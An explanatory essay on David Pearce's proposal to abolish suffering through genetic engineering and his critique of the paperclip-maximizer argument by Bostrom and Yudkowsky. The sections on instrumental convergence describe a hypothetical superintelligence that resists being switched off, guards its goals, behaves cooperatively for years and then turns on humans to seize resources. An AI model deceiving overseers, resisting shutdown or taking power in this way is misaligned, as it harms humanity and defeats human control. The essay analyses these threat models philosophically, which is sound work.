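# David Pearce on abolishing suffering and the risk of paperclip-style AI

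## Pearce's proposal to end suffering, and the AI argument he doubts

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher and an early organiser of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. He argues that biotechnology should be used to end involuntary suffering in all sentient life, mainly through genetic change, and calls this the abolitionist project. Sentient life includes people and other animals that can have experiences such as pain and pleasure.

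Pearce also disputes a well-known argument, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a machine far more intelligent than any human could destroy humanity while pursuing some pointless goal. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Pearce doubts that a digital computer can become that kind of mind, and he considers the biology of suffering and human aggression a bigger problem than rogue AI. His doubts come from the same views on pain, pleasure and consciousness as his proposal to end suffering, and they are hard to follow without knowing that proposal.

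### The manifesto and the movement

Pearce put his manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, online in 1995, the year he set up BLTC Research, a network of websites on transhumanism and pharmacology. He has since revised the wording, and in the current abstract on BLTC Research he calls the project "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible". Its final aim is a world where no experience falls below hedonic zero, the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant. Pearce's favourite precedent is anaesthesia. Two hundred years ago, banishing physical pain from most people's lives would have seemed bizarre, and he expects the idea of banishing mental pain to stop seeming bizarre too. He defends the project as a negative utilitarian, someone who puts reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness.

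In 1998 Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. That year they were also among the 22 people who drafted the movement's statement of principles, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998). The version that the Humanity+ board adopted in 2009 advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including non-human animals and any future artificial intellects. It also lists the alleviation of grave suffering and the reduction of existential risks as urgent priorities, without ranking them. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Pearce became known for his work on suffering and Bostrom for his work on existential risk.

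### Why Pearce looks to genes

Pearce laid out the reasoning in 2007, in talks at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and at a happiness conference. The adapted text, *The Abolitionist Project*, is on his website, HedWeb. He begins by arguing that unpleasant states evolved because they helped genes spread. Anxiety kept our ancestors away from danger, and jealousy led them to guard their mates. Lasting contentment would have been a handicap, since an animal that stayed satisfied after one good meal had less reason to look for the next. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, so how an animal feels matters only as far as it affects the number of copies.

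The result is what psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. People's mood rises after a promotion or falls after they lose a job, then after a while drifts back towards its usual level. This level, the hedonic set-point, differs from person to person, and Pearce cites twin studies as evidence that it is partly heritable. He concludes that wealth, political reform and even eternal youth would leave people on average not much happier than hunter-gatherers, because none of these moves the set-point.

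His evidence for the strong conclusion is thin. He reports that people who become quadriplegic are typically no unhappier six months later. He also uses suicide rates as an objective index of distress, but remarks that they fall in wartime, which would imply that war makes people less distressed. Pearce admits that the comparison with hunter-gatherers is hard to prove without much better brain scanning. But his project needs only the weaker claim that inherited biology limits how far better circumstances can lift a person's mood, and that some people will go on suffering badly in circumstances that anyone would call good.

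If circumstances cannot do the job, something has to act on the brain. Pearce compares three ways of doing so.

The most direct way to end suffering is wireheading, the stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. Pearce is sympathetic to it because the effect does not wear off with use, it harms nobody else, and it removes both physical and psychological pain. His objections are practical. Wireheads have no interest in raising children, so a population of them would lose out to one that did not adopt the practice. A brain in constant bliss also stops responding to what happens around it, which makes it hard to stay intelligent.

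Drugs come next in his order of plausibility. He means future compounds that would keep well-being high for life without escalating doses, unlike recreational euphoriants, which set off the brain's own counter-reactions. He thinks chemists could overcome the technical problems, but the prospect of medicating every human from birth to death bothers him. If the default state of the human mind is that unsatisfactory, he argues, it makes more sense to repair the default. He would keep designer drugs for fine adjustments that people can easily reverse.

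The remaining option is to change genes, and Pearce starts from a small minority of people whom psychiatrists describe as hyperthymic. They are exceedingly happy by ordinary standards, without the mania of bipolar disorder, and tend to be energetic and productive. Their moods still rise and fall in response to events. Pearce wants to make that temperament the norm and then go further, perhaps by adding extra copies of the genes that promote it. The hedonic treadmill would still return people to a baseline mood, but that baseline would be much higher.

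He also predicts that parents will soon be able to choose some of their children's traits, and that most will not choose a gloomy temperament. He concedes that this "isn't a rigorous argument". For other species, he relies on cultured meat to replace farming, and on wildlife contraception and rewritten genomes to replace predation and famine. He thinks this can work without people becoming exceptionally virtuous, as long as kindness requires very little sacrifice. Most shoppers will pay a penny more for free-range eggs, but few will pay twenty pence more.

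### Gradients of bliss

The proposal differs from a plan to make everyone blissful all the time, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's moods now range from −5 to +5, with 0 as hedonic zero, and that a genetic change adds 10 to every one of them.

| Experience | Mood now | Mood after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Burning a hand on the stove | −5 | +5 |
| A dull afternoon | −1 | +9 |
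| Listening to Beethoven | +3 | +13 |
| Listening to Mozart | +4 | +14 |
| The best day of the year | +5 | +15 |

The differences between the experiences stay the same. Mozart still beats Beethoven by one point, and the burnt hand is still ten points worse than the best day of the year. Someone who chooses whichever experience they expect to put them in a better mood will therefore make the same choices among these experiences as before. Pearce uses the term "gradients of bliss" for differences in well-being that still carry information and guide action but lie entirely above hedonic zero. If every entry in the last column were +15 instead, there would be no differences. Mozart would be no better than Beethoven, and the person's mood would give them no reason to take their hand off the stove. Pearce objects to wireheading because it produces this kind of uniform bliss.

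The shift preserves people's preferences between one experience and another, but it can reverse their preferences between an experience and no experience at all, a point Pearce does not dwell on. If dreamless sleep counts as 0, a person today would rather be asleep (0) than burning (−5), but after the shift would rather be burning (+5) than asleep (0). This is Pearce's aim, since he wants a world in which nobody has reason to prefer oblivion. But it is an exception to his promise to leave people's existing preferences mostly intact, and it covers anaesthesia and the wish to die.

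### Would people still pull the hand away?

The obvious objection is that pain protects people. It makes them drop hot pans and rest broken legs, and dissatisfaction and worry get them to study for exams. Pearce replies that pain is useful because of the information it carries, not because it feels awful. An intelligent creature needs, in the words of the HedWeb text, to be "informationally sensitive to differences", wherever on the pleasure-pain scale they fall. A silicon robot can avoid corrosive acid without agony. People could keep a functional analogue of pain, a sharp drop in well-being that never goes below zero, or they could leave dangerous jobs to prostheses and machines. He also disputes that suffering builds character, pointing out that prolonged low mood tends to produce helplessness and that better mood makes people more motivated.

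This shows that the information could survive, but it is less clear whether the urgency would. Severe pain is useful partly because it is hard to ignore, even when a person is enjoying something else. Only evidence about brains can settle whether behaviour follows the size of the drop or the badness of the state itself. If it follows the size of the drop, a fall from +15 to +5 should make a person pull their hand off a hot stove as fast as a fall from +5 to −5. If it follows the badness of the state, a person at +5 might stay by the stove for a while because they still feel fairly good.

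One woman's case bears on Pearce's proposal. In 2019 Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, described a 66-year-old Scottish patient who took only paracetamol after an operation on her thumb joint that is normally very painful. Advisory Board (2019) named her as Jo Cameron. Her hip joint had degenerated severely without hurting. She had a long record of painless cuts, burns and a broken wrist, and she often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed an injury. Eating Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she reported that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence.

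The team traced this to two genetic changes in or near a gene called *FAAH*. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant that weakens the enzyme. She also lacks a stretch of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which the team named *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood held 70 per cent more anandamide than that of a comparison group of four people, and about three times as much of two related substances.

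Further evidence supports the mechanism. When Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, cut the same stretch from one of the two chromosome copies in human kidney cells, the *FAAH* gene produced about half as much messenger RNA. Cameron's son, who has the deletion but not the weakening variant, is partly insensitive to pain, which also fits the mechanism. In the report by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), David Finn of the National University of Ireland, who was not involved in the work, said the case confirmed a large body of preclinical evidence that blocking *FAAH* reduces pain.

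Pearce puts great weight on the case because it shows that a person can reach seventy, fit and active, with two children and an optimistic outlook, while feeling almost no pain and scoring at the bottom of the scale for anxiety. Her life challenges the view that people cannot function without a normal amount of misery.

But she is a weak test of the reply about functional analogues because she does not seem to have one. Her pain signal is largely missing, and nothing pleasant but urgent has replaced it. She noticed burns by their smell, too late to avoid scars on her arms and hands. The questionnaires do not help much either, because a zero means an absence of symptoms and cannot show whether her good moods vary in an informative way above hedonic zero. One patient also cannot show how often the same genes would lead to bad outcomes. Doctors found Cameron because she had lived long enough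 to need a new thumb joint, and someone with her genes who died young of an unnoticed injury would not be in the literature. Her memory lapses may also come from these genes, since mice with blocked *FAAH* show short-term memory deficits.

Attempts to copy the effect with drugs have gone poorly. Over twenty years companies developed many compounds that block the enzyme, but as Mikaeili and colleagues note, none had reached the clinic by 2023. One killed a trial participant, though later work attributed the death to the compound's effects on other targets, not to blocking *FAAH*. These failures give some support to Pearce's preference for genes over drugs, but they also show that a treatment can remain far off even when the relevant gene is known.

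### Where embryo editing stands

Pearce's proposal works through reproduction, so the state of embryo editing matters to it. In September 2026, a team led from Columbia University published in *Nature* a comparison of two editing methods in human embryos not intended for pregnancy. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), from the institute of several co-authors, reports that early embryos repair single-strand damage well but double-strand breaks much less reliably. That favours base editing, which nicks one strand, over the older CRISPR–Cas9 method, which cuts both. The first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said that many safety questions remain before anyone can consider clinical use.

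Two of those questions already arose in the preprint of the same study. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, most of the edited embryos were mosaics, with genomes that varied from cell to cell, and the embryos survived only when the researchers delivered the editing tool as a protein. The edited genes affect cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin. The only publicly known births from edited embryos are still those from He Jiankui's experiment in China, which was announced in 2018 and led to three years in prison for He.

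Commercial work on embryo editing is continuing anyway. Undark (2026) reported that the start-up Manhattan Genomics closed in March over a conflict between its founders, and that one of them, Cathy Tie, then launched Origin Genomics. The new company hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. However, US regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies, as NPR (2025) noted when Tie announced the earlier venture. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its 2024 guidance on heritable editing after protests, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the public consultation that began in October.

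Choosing among embryos is much further along than editing them. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) features Herasight, a company that screens embryos for health risks and for traits such as height, longevity and IQ. This supports Pearce's 2007 forecast that parents would start to make such choices. He also forecast that they will choose a higher hedonic set-point, but nobody has yet found out which genes would produce one. Selection can only use gene variants the two parents already carry, so the far higher set-points he has in mind would require editing on a scale that nobody has tried in an embryo meant to live.

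### From paperclips to extinction

Bostrom set out the argument that Pearce doubts in the same period. It comes down to four premises:

1. Intelligence and final goals are independent of each other.
2. For most final goals, gaining power and resources is a useful step.
3. A sufficiently capable system could overpower humans.
4. None of this requires the system to be conscious.

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on a beach, calculating the digits of pi and maximising the number of paperclips. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that could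 rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he deliberately leaves out anything like wisdom. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a brilliant planner, which is all the argument requires. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction of which goals real systems will have, although Bostrom thinks a simple goal would be easier to build in than a human-like set of values. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*,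 defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

Bostrom calls the second premise instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires more resources. Even a modest goal offers little protection. A system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can, once it has made them, use more resources to check the count, then to check the check, and so on, as long as it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing to get those resources. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, such as an agent facing rivals of similar strength, which may not find expansion worthwhile.

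The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI of great power that destroys humanity as a side effect of making paperclips. It could have reason to harm people because they might try to switch it off and because, as Bostrom adds in a footnote, they "certainly constitute physical resources". It could behave well for years because cooperation served its goal, then turn on people once it expected to make more paperclips without them. The third premise is that the AI would win such a conflict. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom assumes this more than he argues for it. He supposes that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage and works out what would follow.

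Bostrom's paper does not state the premise about consciousness as a separate claim. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog that reconstructed the argument, counted two theses that he defends openly and one that he leaves implicit. But the irrelevance of consciousness follows from his definition of intelligence, which concerns what a system can work out, not what it feels. He objects to other writers' talk of AI "drives" because the word suggests a felt urge, and he notes that people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

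Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasizing how companies now make AI. They argue that developers cannot choose precisely what an AI will end up pursuing, because they train it instead of designing it line by line. The risk they describe therefore doesn't require anyone to specify a foolish goal such as making paperclips. This fills a gap in the 2012 argument, which shows that a capable system with alien goals is possible but gives little reason why anyone would build one.

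Pearce denies that intelligence and goals are independent in what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, a mind that masters both formal reasoning and the whole range of conscious experience. He also denies that a system without consciousness could do everything needed to overpower humanity. In 2007 he already doubted that a conventional computer would ever be "interestingly conscious", which at the time was good news because it meant that machines could take over unpleasant work without suffering. But the robot that avoids acid and feels nothing is awkward for his argument about AI. It is a simple example of Bostrom's point that a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything, and Pearce needs to explain why such a system could avoid acid but not achieve more ambitious goals.

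## Whether a superintelligence would have to care about suffering

Pearce and Bostrom mean different things by intelligence. Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, counts much more, including the ability to have experiences and to understand other people's. He concedes that "intelligence" is a folk concept, so anyone who defines it is partly choosing how to use the word. His own definition, which he calls provisional, lists six things that a full-spectrum superintelligence must have:

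1. It joins separately processed features, such as colour and motion, into one experienced scene, and it keeps this inner model of its surroundings up to date in almost real time.
2. It has a self, or something equivalent, so that the intelligence belongs to somebody.
3. It can take the perspective of other minds, down to nested cases such as what he believes that she hopes that they fear.
4. It can tell the important from the trivial. Pearce contrasts Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, with savants who perform feats of calendar calculation.
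5. It can reason and solve problems in many kinds of consciousness, including dreams, psychedelic states and states that nobody has had yet.
6. It is good at formal reasoning, which covers pattern-matching, rule-following, mathematics and language. IQ tests measure roughly this.

Faster computers clearly advance formal reasoning, Pearce writes, but he finds the picture "murkier" for everything else on the list.

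Some of the items, such as solving problems while dreaming, require experience by definition. A system with no experiences could still satisfy others, for example by predicting what a person hopes and fears or ranking facts by how much they affect its goal. It could therefore fall well short of Pearce's standard and still be superintelligent by Bostrom's. Much of their dispute comes from this difference in standards, because each man could be right about the kind of mind he is describing.

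### A biological intelligence explosion

In the usual story of an intelligence explosion, an AI rewrites its own code, gets better at doing so, and repeats. Pearce expects the same loop in people who rewrite their own genes. Choosing and editing embryos would raise intelligence and mood from one generation to the next, but he thinks this would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. The explosion itself would come from adults editing the genes in their own bodies, which he expects later this century. Each round of edits would make them smarter and so better at designing the next. They would use AI to simulate an edit before trying it, and implanted chips would supply formal knowledge on demand. He therefore expects humans to merge with AI rather than lose out to it.

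Pearce's own example shows how hard this would be. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the edit might compensate with a variant of another gene, *SCN9A*, that raises the pain threshold, and would then have to consider how the two edits interact. Pearce admits such complications would multiply quickly, and he counts on software to manage them. He also admits that long-term trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most proposals. He thinks people will experiment on themselves anyway, and expects accidents and personal tragedies.

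People are less suited than software to an intelligence explosion. Programmers can copy a program, change it, test it and discard the failures, as Pearce himself notes, but nobody can do that with a living brain. Pearce has since added to the online version of *The Biointelligence Explosion* that CRISPR–Cas9 editing is "a gamechanger", but he has kept his estimate of hundreds or thousands of years for the embryo route. The loop also would not produce full-spectrum minds by itself, because people who wanted to be cleverer could choose edits that improve their formal reasoning without changing their sympathy for others.

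### From understanding pain to caring about it

Suppose, though, that a full-spectrum superintelligence did exist. Pearce argues that it would be benevolent. He does not number his steps, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Experiences are objective facts about the world.
2. A superintelligence must represent all the important facts.
3. To represent agony fully is to grasp that it matters.
4. Whoever grasps that agony matters is moved to act against it.

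Sociopaths seem to be a counterexample, since some of them score well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer but do not care. Pearce replies that they understand less than they seem to. Someone can know that a burn has set off certain nerves and that the victim will scream, yet have little idea what the burn feels like. Pearce thinks that minds vary in how fully they represent others' feelings, and that nearly everyone does it badly because evolution favoured animals that treated themselves as the centre of the world. He therefore calls ordinary indifference to others "an intellectual failure" as well as a moral one.

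Bostrom and Yudkowsky can accept that experiences are objective facts. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to detect when people are in pain, if only because pain changes how they behave. But it's unclear what Pearce means by "important". For a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, a fact is important if it bears on that goal, and Pearce says that what matters is "hugely contentious". If he means that a superintelligence must represent every fact, he is requiring something no finite mind could do. If he means the facts that matter morally, he needs to explain why a mind with other goals would bother with them.

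It is more plausible that anyone who fully represents agony grasps that it matters. A person in agony does not doubt that it is bad. But they learn only that the pain is terrible for whoever has it, and another mind could learn the same thing and still ask why it should do anything about it. Pearce answers that this question rests on the illusion of being the centre of the world. In his view, a mind free of that illusion would have no reason to count its own pain for more than anyone else's.

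### Feeling another person's pain

Pearce models a full-spectrum superintelligence on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare human condition. He says people with the condition may feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get cut, and that they also share other people's pleasure. He suggests engineering a more general form of the condition into everyone, and claims that it makes deliberate unfriendliness "in effect, biologically impossible". A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a far more powerful version of it.

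Sharing someone's pain gives a person a motive, but the motive may only be to stop feeling it. They could do that by helping the victim, looking away or taking a painkiller. A general with the condition could still order an air raid on a city he will never see. People also put up with their own pain when they want something enough, as they do when training for a marathon, and a mind that shared its victims' pain might put up with that too.

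Pearce deals with part of this. He allows that "primitive" mirror-touch synaesthetes could be evil in one sense, because they are too limited to work out what would be best for all sentient beings. A full-spectrum superintelligence would not have those limits, so it would know about the suffering even if it looked away. But it could edit the shared pain out of itself. Pearce expects such minds to arise by editing themselves, so he needs to explain why they would keep this feeling.

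Pearce's discussion of telepathy also counts against him. He imagines people linking their brains with scanners so that they can read each other's thoughts. He predicts that most would find it traumatic and that society would collapse in acrimony, because too many human thoughts are ill-natured. He makes an exception for people permanently on something like the drug ecstasy. So by his own account, access to other minds does not make people kind unless something else has already made them kind.

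Even a mind that felt everyone's pain and wanted to end it could be dangerous to humans. Pearce denies that it would be friendly to humans in particular, and he doubts that it would want humans, as violent, meat-eating apes, to stay as they are. It might rebuild each of them as a "blissful smart angel". He promises only that it could not hurt anyone wantonly, so it could still do much that people today would object to.

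### Jane's hamburger

In 2013 Pearce defended these ideas on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, in a discussion of *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), an introduction to rational choice by the pseudonymous crazy88 and another member. In one example, Jane is choosing a meal at an unfamiliar restaurant. The monkfish will be wonderful if the chef is good and terrible if not. The hamburger will be edible either way, and ordering nothing will leave her hungry. Because the hamburger is better than ordering nothing whether or not the chef is good, a rational Jane would prefer it to going without.

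Pearce commented that Jane "is still irrational" because she has ignored the cow's much stronger preference not to die. Other members replied that they used "rationality" to mean believing true things and getting what you want, whatever that is. But crazy88 had defined the subject as what an ideal agent with infinite computing power would choose. Pearce used this definition to argue that an ideal agent would understand the cow's point of view, so the standard should not include Jane's ignorance.

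Pearce's best analogy came later in the discussion, after a critic said that favouring your own preferences might make you a bastard but could not make you irrational. Pearce asked about someone who steals from their own pension fund. Most people would call that irrational, even though the thief does not now feel the hardship that the theft will cause at seventy. If it is irrational to ignore pains you will have in thirty years, it is fair to ask why it is not irrational to ignore the pains that others have today. Another member answered that the boundary around a person is not arbitrary, since persons can make enforceable contracts and compete as units, while "all sentient beings" cannot. That explains why people draw the line there, but it does not show that rationality requires it. Even if Pearce is right about this, he has shown only that Jane falls short of a demanding standard, not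 that a powerful machine would have to meet it.

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not have to care about suffering. In his view, Jane has no false beliefs about being special. She models the world accurately and then picks the action that gets her the most burgers. Modeling the world accurately means predicting it accurately, and a paperclip maximizer, which the forum nicknamed Clippy, could do that as well as anyone. If it needed to know your secrets to persuade you, it would know them. It would even know why philosophers write papers about consciousness. It would understand exactly why your pain is compelling to you but would not be moved by it, because your pain is not "a future paperclip".

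Pearce replied that two agents with perfect knowledge of each other's experiences could hardly stay in conflict, and compared the idea to "two mirror-touch synaesthetes having a fist fight". A member called Kyre then proposed "Cow Satan", a being that has studied slaughter for centuries, has experienced it in simulation, understands a cow's wish to live better than any cow does, and gives that wish no weight. Pearce said Cow Satan was impossible because the idea hid a contradiction, but he never derived the contradiction. Instead, he asked why mirror-touch synaesthetes do not wantonly harm each other, returning to the analogy that Kyre's example was meant to test.

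Another member said that he had burned ants with a magnifying glass, had enjoyed it partly because they were suffering, and would not change his mind whatever facts Pearce gave him. Pearce answered that anyone who enjoys another creature's panic misrepresents it in their own mind. He suggested that the brain's own opioids distort their perception, much as an electrode in the right place can make everything seem funny, even your child drowning. This answer is ingenious, but it makes his theory hard to test, because no sadist could be a counterexample if he counts everyone who doesn't care about suffering as someone who hasn't understood it.

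Pearce also conceded that if the thought of too few paperclips caused a machine superhuman anguish, the machine would be entitled to put that anguish ahead of mere human despair. So on his own view, impartial concern for suffering could favour making paperclips. He said he did not know what a posthuman superintelligence would actually want.

### Liking without wanting

Yudkowsky thought the dispute depended on whether any fact motivates every mind that knows it, and he thinks none does. He agrees that happiness is objectively important, but he means that it meets a standard that humans care about and other minds may not. He argued that Pearce had mistaken his own motivation for a property of happiness. The brain has information about what it is driven to seek, and from the inside this looks like a desirability in happiness itself. So when people imagine another mind fully understanding happiness,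 they imagine it being motivated in the same way. Yudkowsky said he had once held this view and had given it up in 2003.

Pearce responded by asking whether Yudkowsky thought a mind needed motivation to be blissfully happy. He had heard that heroin brings bliss without desire. He said researchers could produce pure bliss without motivation by knocking out the brain's dopamine system and stimulating opioid receptors in two small "hedonic hotspots". They could also produce desire without pleasure by turning up the dopamine system and disabling the opioid pathways. Yudkowsky said he was near the limit of what he could answer confidently. He replied that an experience is not positive reinforcement unless it leaves some wish to repeat it, as the memory of heroin does. He also thought a being that had lost all capacity for desire would have lost its capacity for happiness.

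This evidence counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. If a brain can produce pleasure without motivation, then the pleasantness of pleasure is more than a sign of motivation. But the evidence weakens Pearce's own argument more, because that argument assumes that anyone who fully grasps a feeling will be moved by it. The person in bliss presumably grasps what bliss is like as well as anyone could, yet has no urge to do anything. Pearce could reply that agony is different and always makes people want to act. That may be true, but the evidence he cited is about pleasure, so he would need separate evidence about pain.

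Yudkowsky already knew the distinction from Pearce's website, where he had read about it at sixteen, and he told Pearce that he "used to be a Pearcean". The Superhappies, a species of aliens in one of his stories, came out of that period. He did not think the distinction mattered much to their disagreement. When Pearce remarked that people could support a higher hedonic set-point without accepting any of his theories about consciousness, Yudkowsky agreed that future minds should be happy most of the time, but he no longer wanted to be extremely happy all the time. He had accepted constant extreme happiness as a duty when he believed that the universe had a built-in scale of value, and he saw no reason to want it after he dropped that belief.

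### Two questions about modelling pain

Another member pointed out that the exchange had treated two questions as one: whether a mind can model pain accurately without feeling it, and whether a mind that feels pain must want it to stop.

If a mind can model pain without feeling it, a superintelligence could know how a cow will react to a knife, and why, without acquiring any motive to put the knife down. The same member suggested that a mind might even represent one experience using a quite different one. Pearce would say that a model of pain without the feeling leaves out a fact, namely what the pain is like. That may be true, but a machine whose goal is to predict and control behaviour needs that fact only if it improves the predictions.

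Even if accurate modelling requires feeling, the feeling might not control what a superintelligence does. The philosopher David Lewis described "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but has none of its usual effects on behaviour. Some philosophers would deny that this is pain, because they think wanting pain to stop is part of what pain is. That view would help Pearce, but the wish might still have no effect on the rest of the mind. A superintelligence that simulated a frightened cow might contain the cow's fear only in some "tiny powerless portion" of itself. As a human parallel, Yudkowsky said that he knew exactly why the villain of his novel wanted to kill people and could write about the urge from the villain's point of view, but did not feel compelled to kill anyone. Pearce can reply that a novelist only imagines the urge, whereas the superintelligence would really feel the cow's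 fear. He would still have to show that the fear would govern what the whole system does.

### The machine that Pearce allows

The argument so far concerns minds that feel, but in the same chapter Pearce grants that a digital zombie, his term for a computer system that behaves intelligently but has no experiences, could help or harm sentient beings. Someone might program it to turn the world's matter into utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, or into its opposite, "dolorium". It would do either "without the slightest insight" into what it was doing. Pearce calls this "at least a notional risk". On LessWrong he went further, saying that one could imagine "narrow" superintelligences turning cows and humans alike into paperclips.

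That is very close to the scenario Pearce disputes. Bostrom's argument never required the machine to understand what pain is like. Pearce can consistently say that this machine is not a full-spectrum superintelligence, but it could still turn people into paperclips. Even if every full-spectrum mind is benevolent, narrower systems can have any goal that someone gives them, and that is all Bostrom's argument needs if those systems can become powerful enough.

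Pearce gives little reason to expect benevolent full-spectrum minds to arrive before a dangerous narrow system, though they might protect everyone else if they did. He opens the chapter by contrasting slow genetic evolution with fast progress in AI, and says timescale is the biggest problem with every biological cure for human unfriendliness. He expects people to keep relying on messy political compromise for centuries. If a dangerous narrow system appeared in the meantime, ordinary humans would have to stop it themselves, unless its lack of conscious experience kept it from becoming powerful enough to threaten them.

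## Whether a machine without consciousness could overpower humanity

Pearce doubts that a machine with no experiences could ever overpower humanity. His argument has four steps:

1. To act intelligently in an open environment, where almost anything can turn up, an agent needs a unified model of its surroundings that keeps pace with events.
2. Animals have such a model because of phenomenal binding, the joining of separately processed features into one experienced object or scene.
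3. Classical computers, including those that run today's AI, cannot bind.
4. A classical computer therefore cannot watch, predict and outwit people well enough to take over.

Much of this comes from *The Biointelligence Explosion*. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) spelled out what seizing power would involve. Both texts date from 2012, but he has since revised the online versions, so some of the wording may be newer. Even there, he writes that the argument "isn't decisive" and that it is probably safest to stay agnostic about what robots will manage.

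### What binding does

When a red ball rolls past, some of your neurons respond to its colour, others to its edges and others to its motion. These signals never meet at a single place in the brain, yet you see one red ball moving. Nobody knows how this happens, and neuroscientists call it the binding problem.

Pearce thinks binding is what makes waking consciousness useful. In an interview, *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (Vinding and Pearce, 2021), he points out that a brain in dreamless sleep still processes a great deal of information, but an animal that spent its life in that state would starve or get eaten.

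Pearce's evidence comes from people whose binding has partly broken down. People with motion blindness, or akinetopsia, see objects but not their movement. Zihl, von Cramon and Mai described the best-known patient in *Selective disturbance of movement vision after bilateral brain damage* (1983). She had trouble pouring tea because the liquid looked frozen, and trouble crossing the street because a car that seemed far away was suddenly very near. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time. At a football match they might see a player or the ball, but not the 22 players at once.

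These disorders show that people depend heavily on combining information about their surroundings, but the brain damage disrupts the processing as well as the experience, so they don't show that the combined information has to be experienced. The motion-blind woman had lost tissue that works out how things move, and any system that lost this ability would struggle with traffic, whether or not it was conscious. Pearce needs a case in which a person is helpless even though the processing is intact and only the experience is missing.

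### The quantum conjecture

Pearce's argument that computers cannot bind starts from a gap in physics, which describes how things behave and relate to each other but not what they are in themselves. People know only their own experience from the inside. Pearce therefore suggests that experience is the intrinsic nature of everything physical, though most of it comes in pieces too simple to count as minds.

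That leaves the question of how specks of experience become one mind. In their interview, Magnus Vinding boiled Pearce's answer down to four claims, and Pearce accepted the summary:

1. People have unified minds.
2. A mind is identical with something physical.
3. There must therefore be a physical state that is unified in the same way.
4. Only a coherent quantum superposition fits.

A superposition is a single quantum state that combines several alternatives, such as an electron spinning both up and down. Pearce conjectures that when you see the red ball, the neurons for colour, edges and motion are briefly in one superposition, and that this state is your experience of the ball.

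In *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, Pearce argues that a digital computer could not be a conscious mind even if each of its 1s and 0s were a speck of experience. Running a program would move the specks around without merging them, however fast or complicated the program was. The program would also fail if the bits blurred into superpositions. He concludes that digital computers can function only because they are not conscious minds. He makes an exception for quantum computers, whose future abilities he says he cannot predict.

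The first three claims are easier to accept than the fourth. Vinding pointed out that someone could hold no beliefs about quantum states in the brain and still doubt that today's computers have unified minds.

### Tegmark's calculation

The physicist Max Tegmark had already worked out how long a superposition could last in a brain. A superposition lasts only until information about which alternative is the case reaches its surroundings. It then decoheres and, for practical purposes, behaves as if only one alternative were the case.

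Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, roughly a million sodium ions cross a membrane about 10 nanometres thick, so in the superposition all of those ions would be both inside and outside the cell. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on, because the molecule's quantum wavelength is only about 0.03 nanometres. With a million ions in warm salty water, the first such collision happens almost immediately.

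Pearce's conjecture needs superpositions of neurons, which Tegmark estimated last 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The brain processes relevant to thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. Tegmark's estimate was longer, 10⁻¹³ seconds, for microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells that feature in a rival quantum theory of consciousness by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff. Hameroff and two colleagues dispute the microtubule figure in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, but they agree that superpositions of neurons firing are unlikely.

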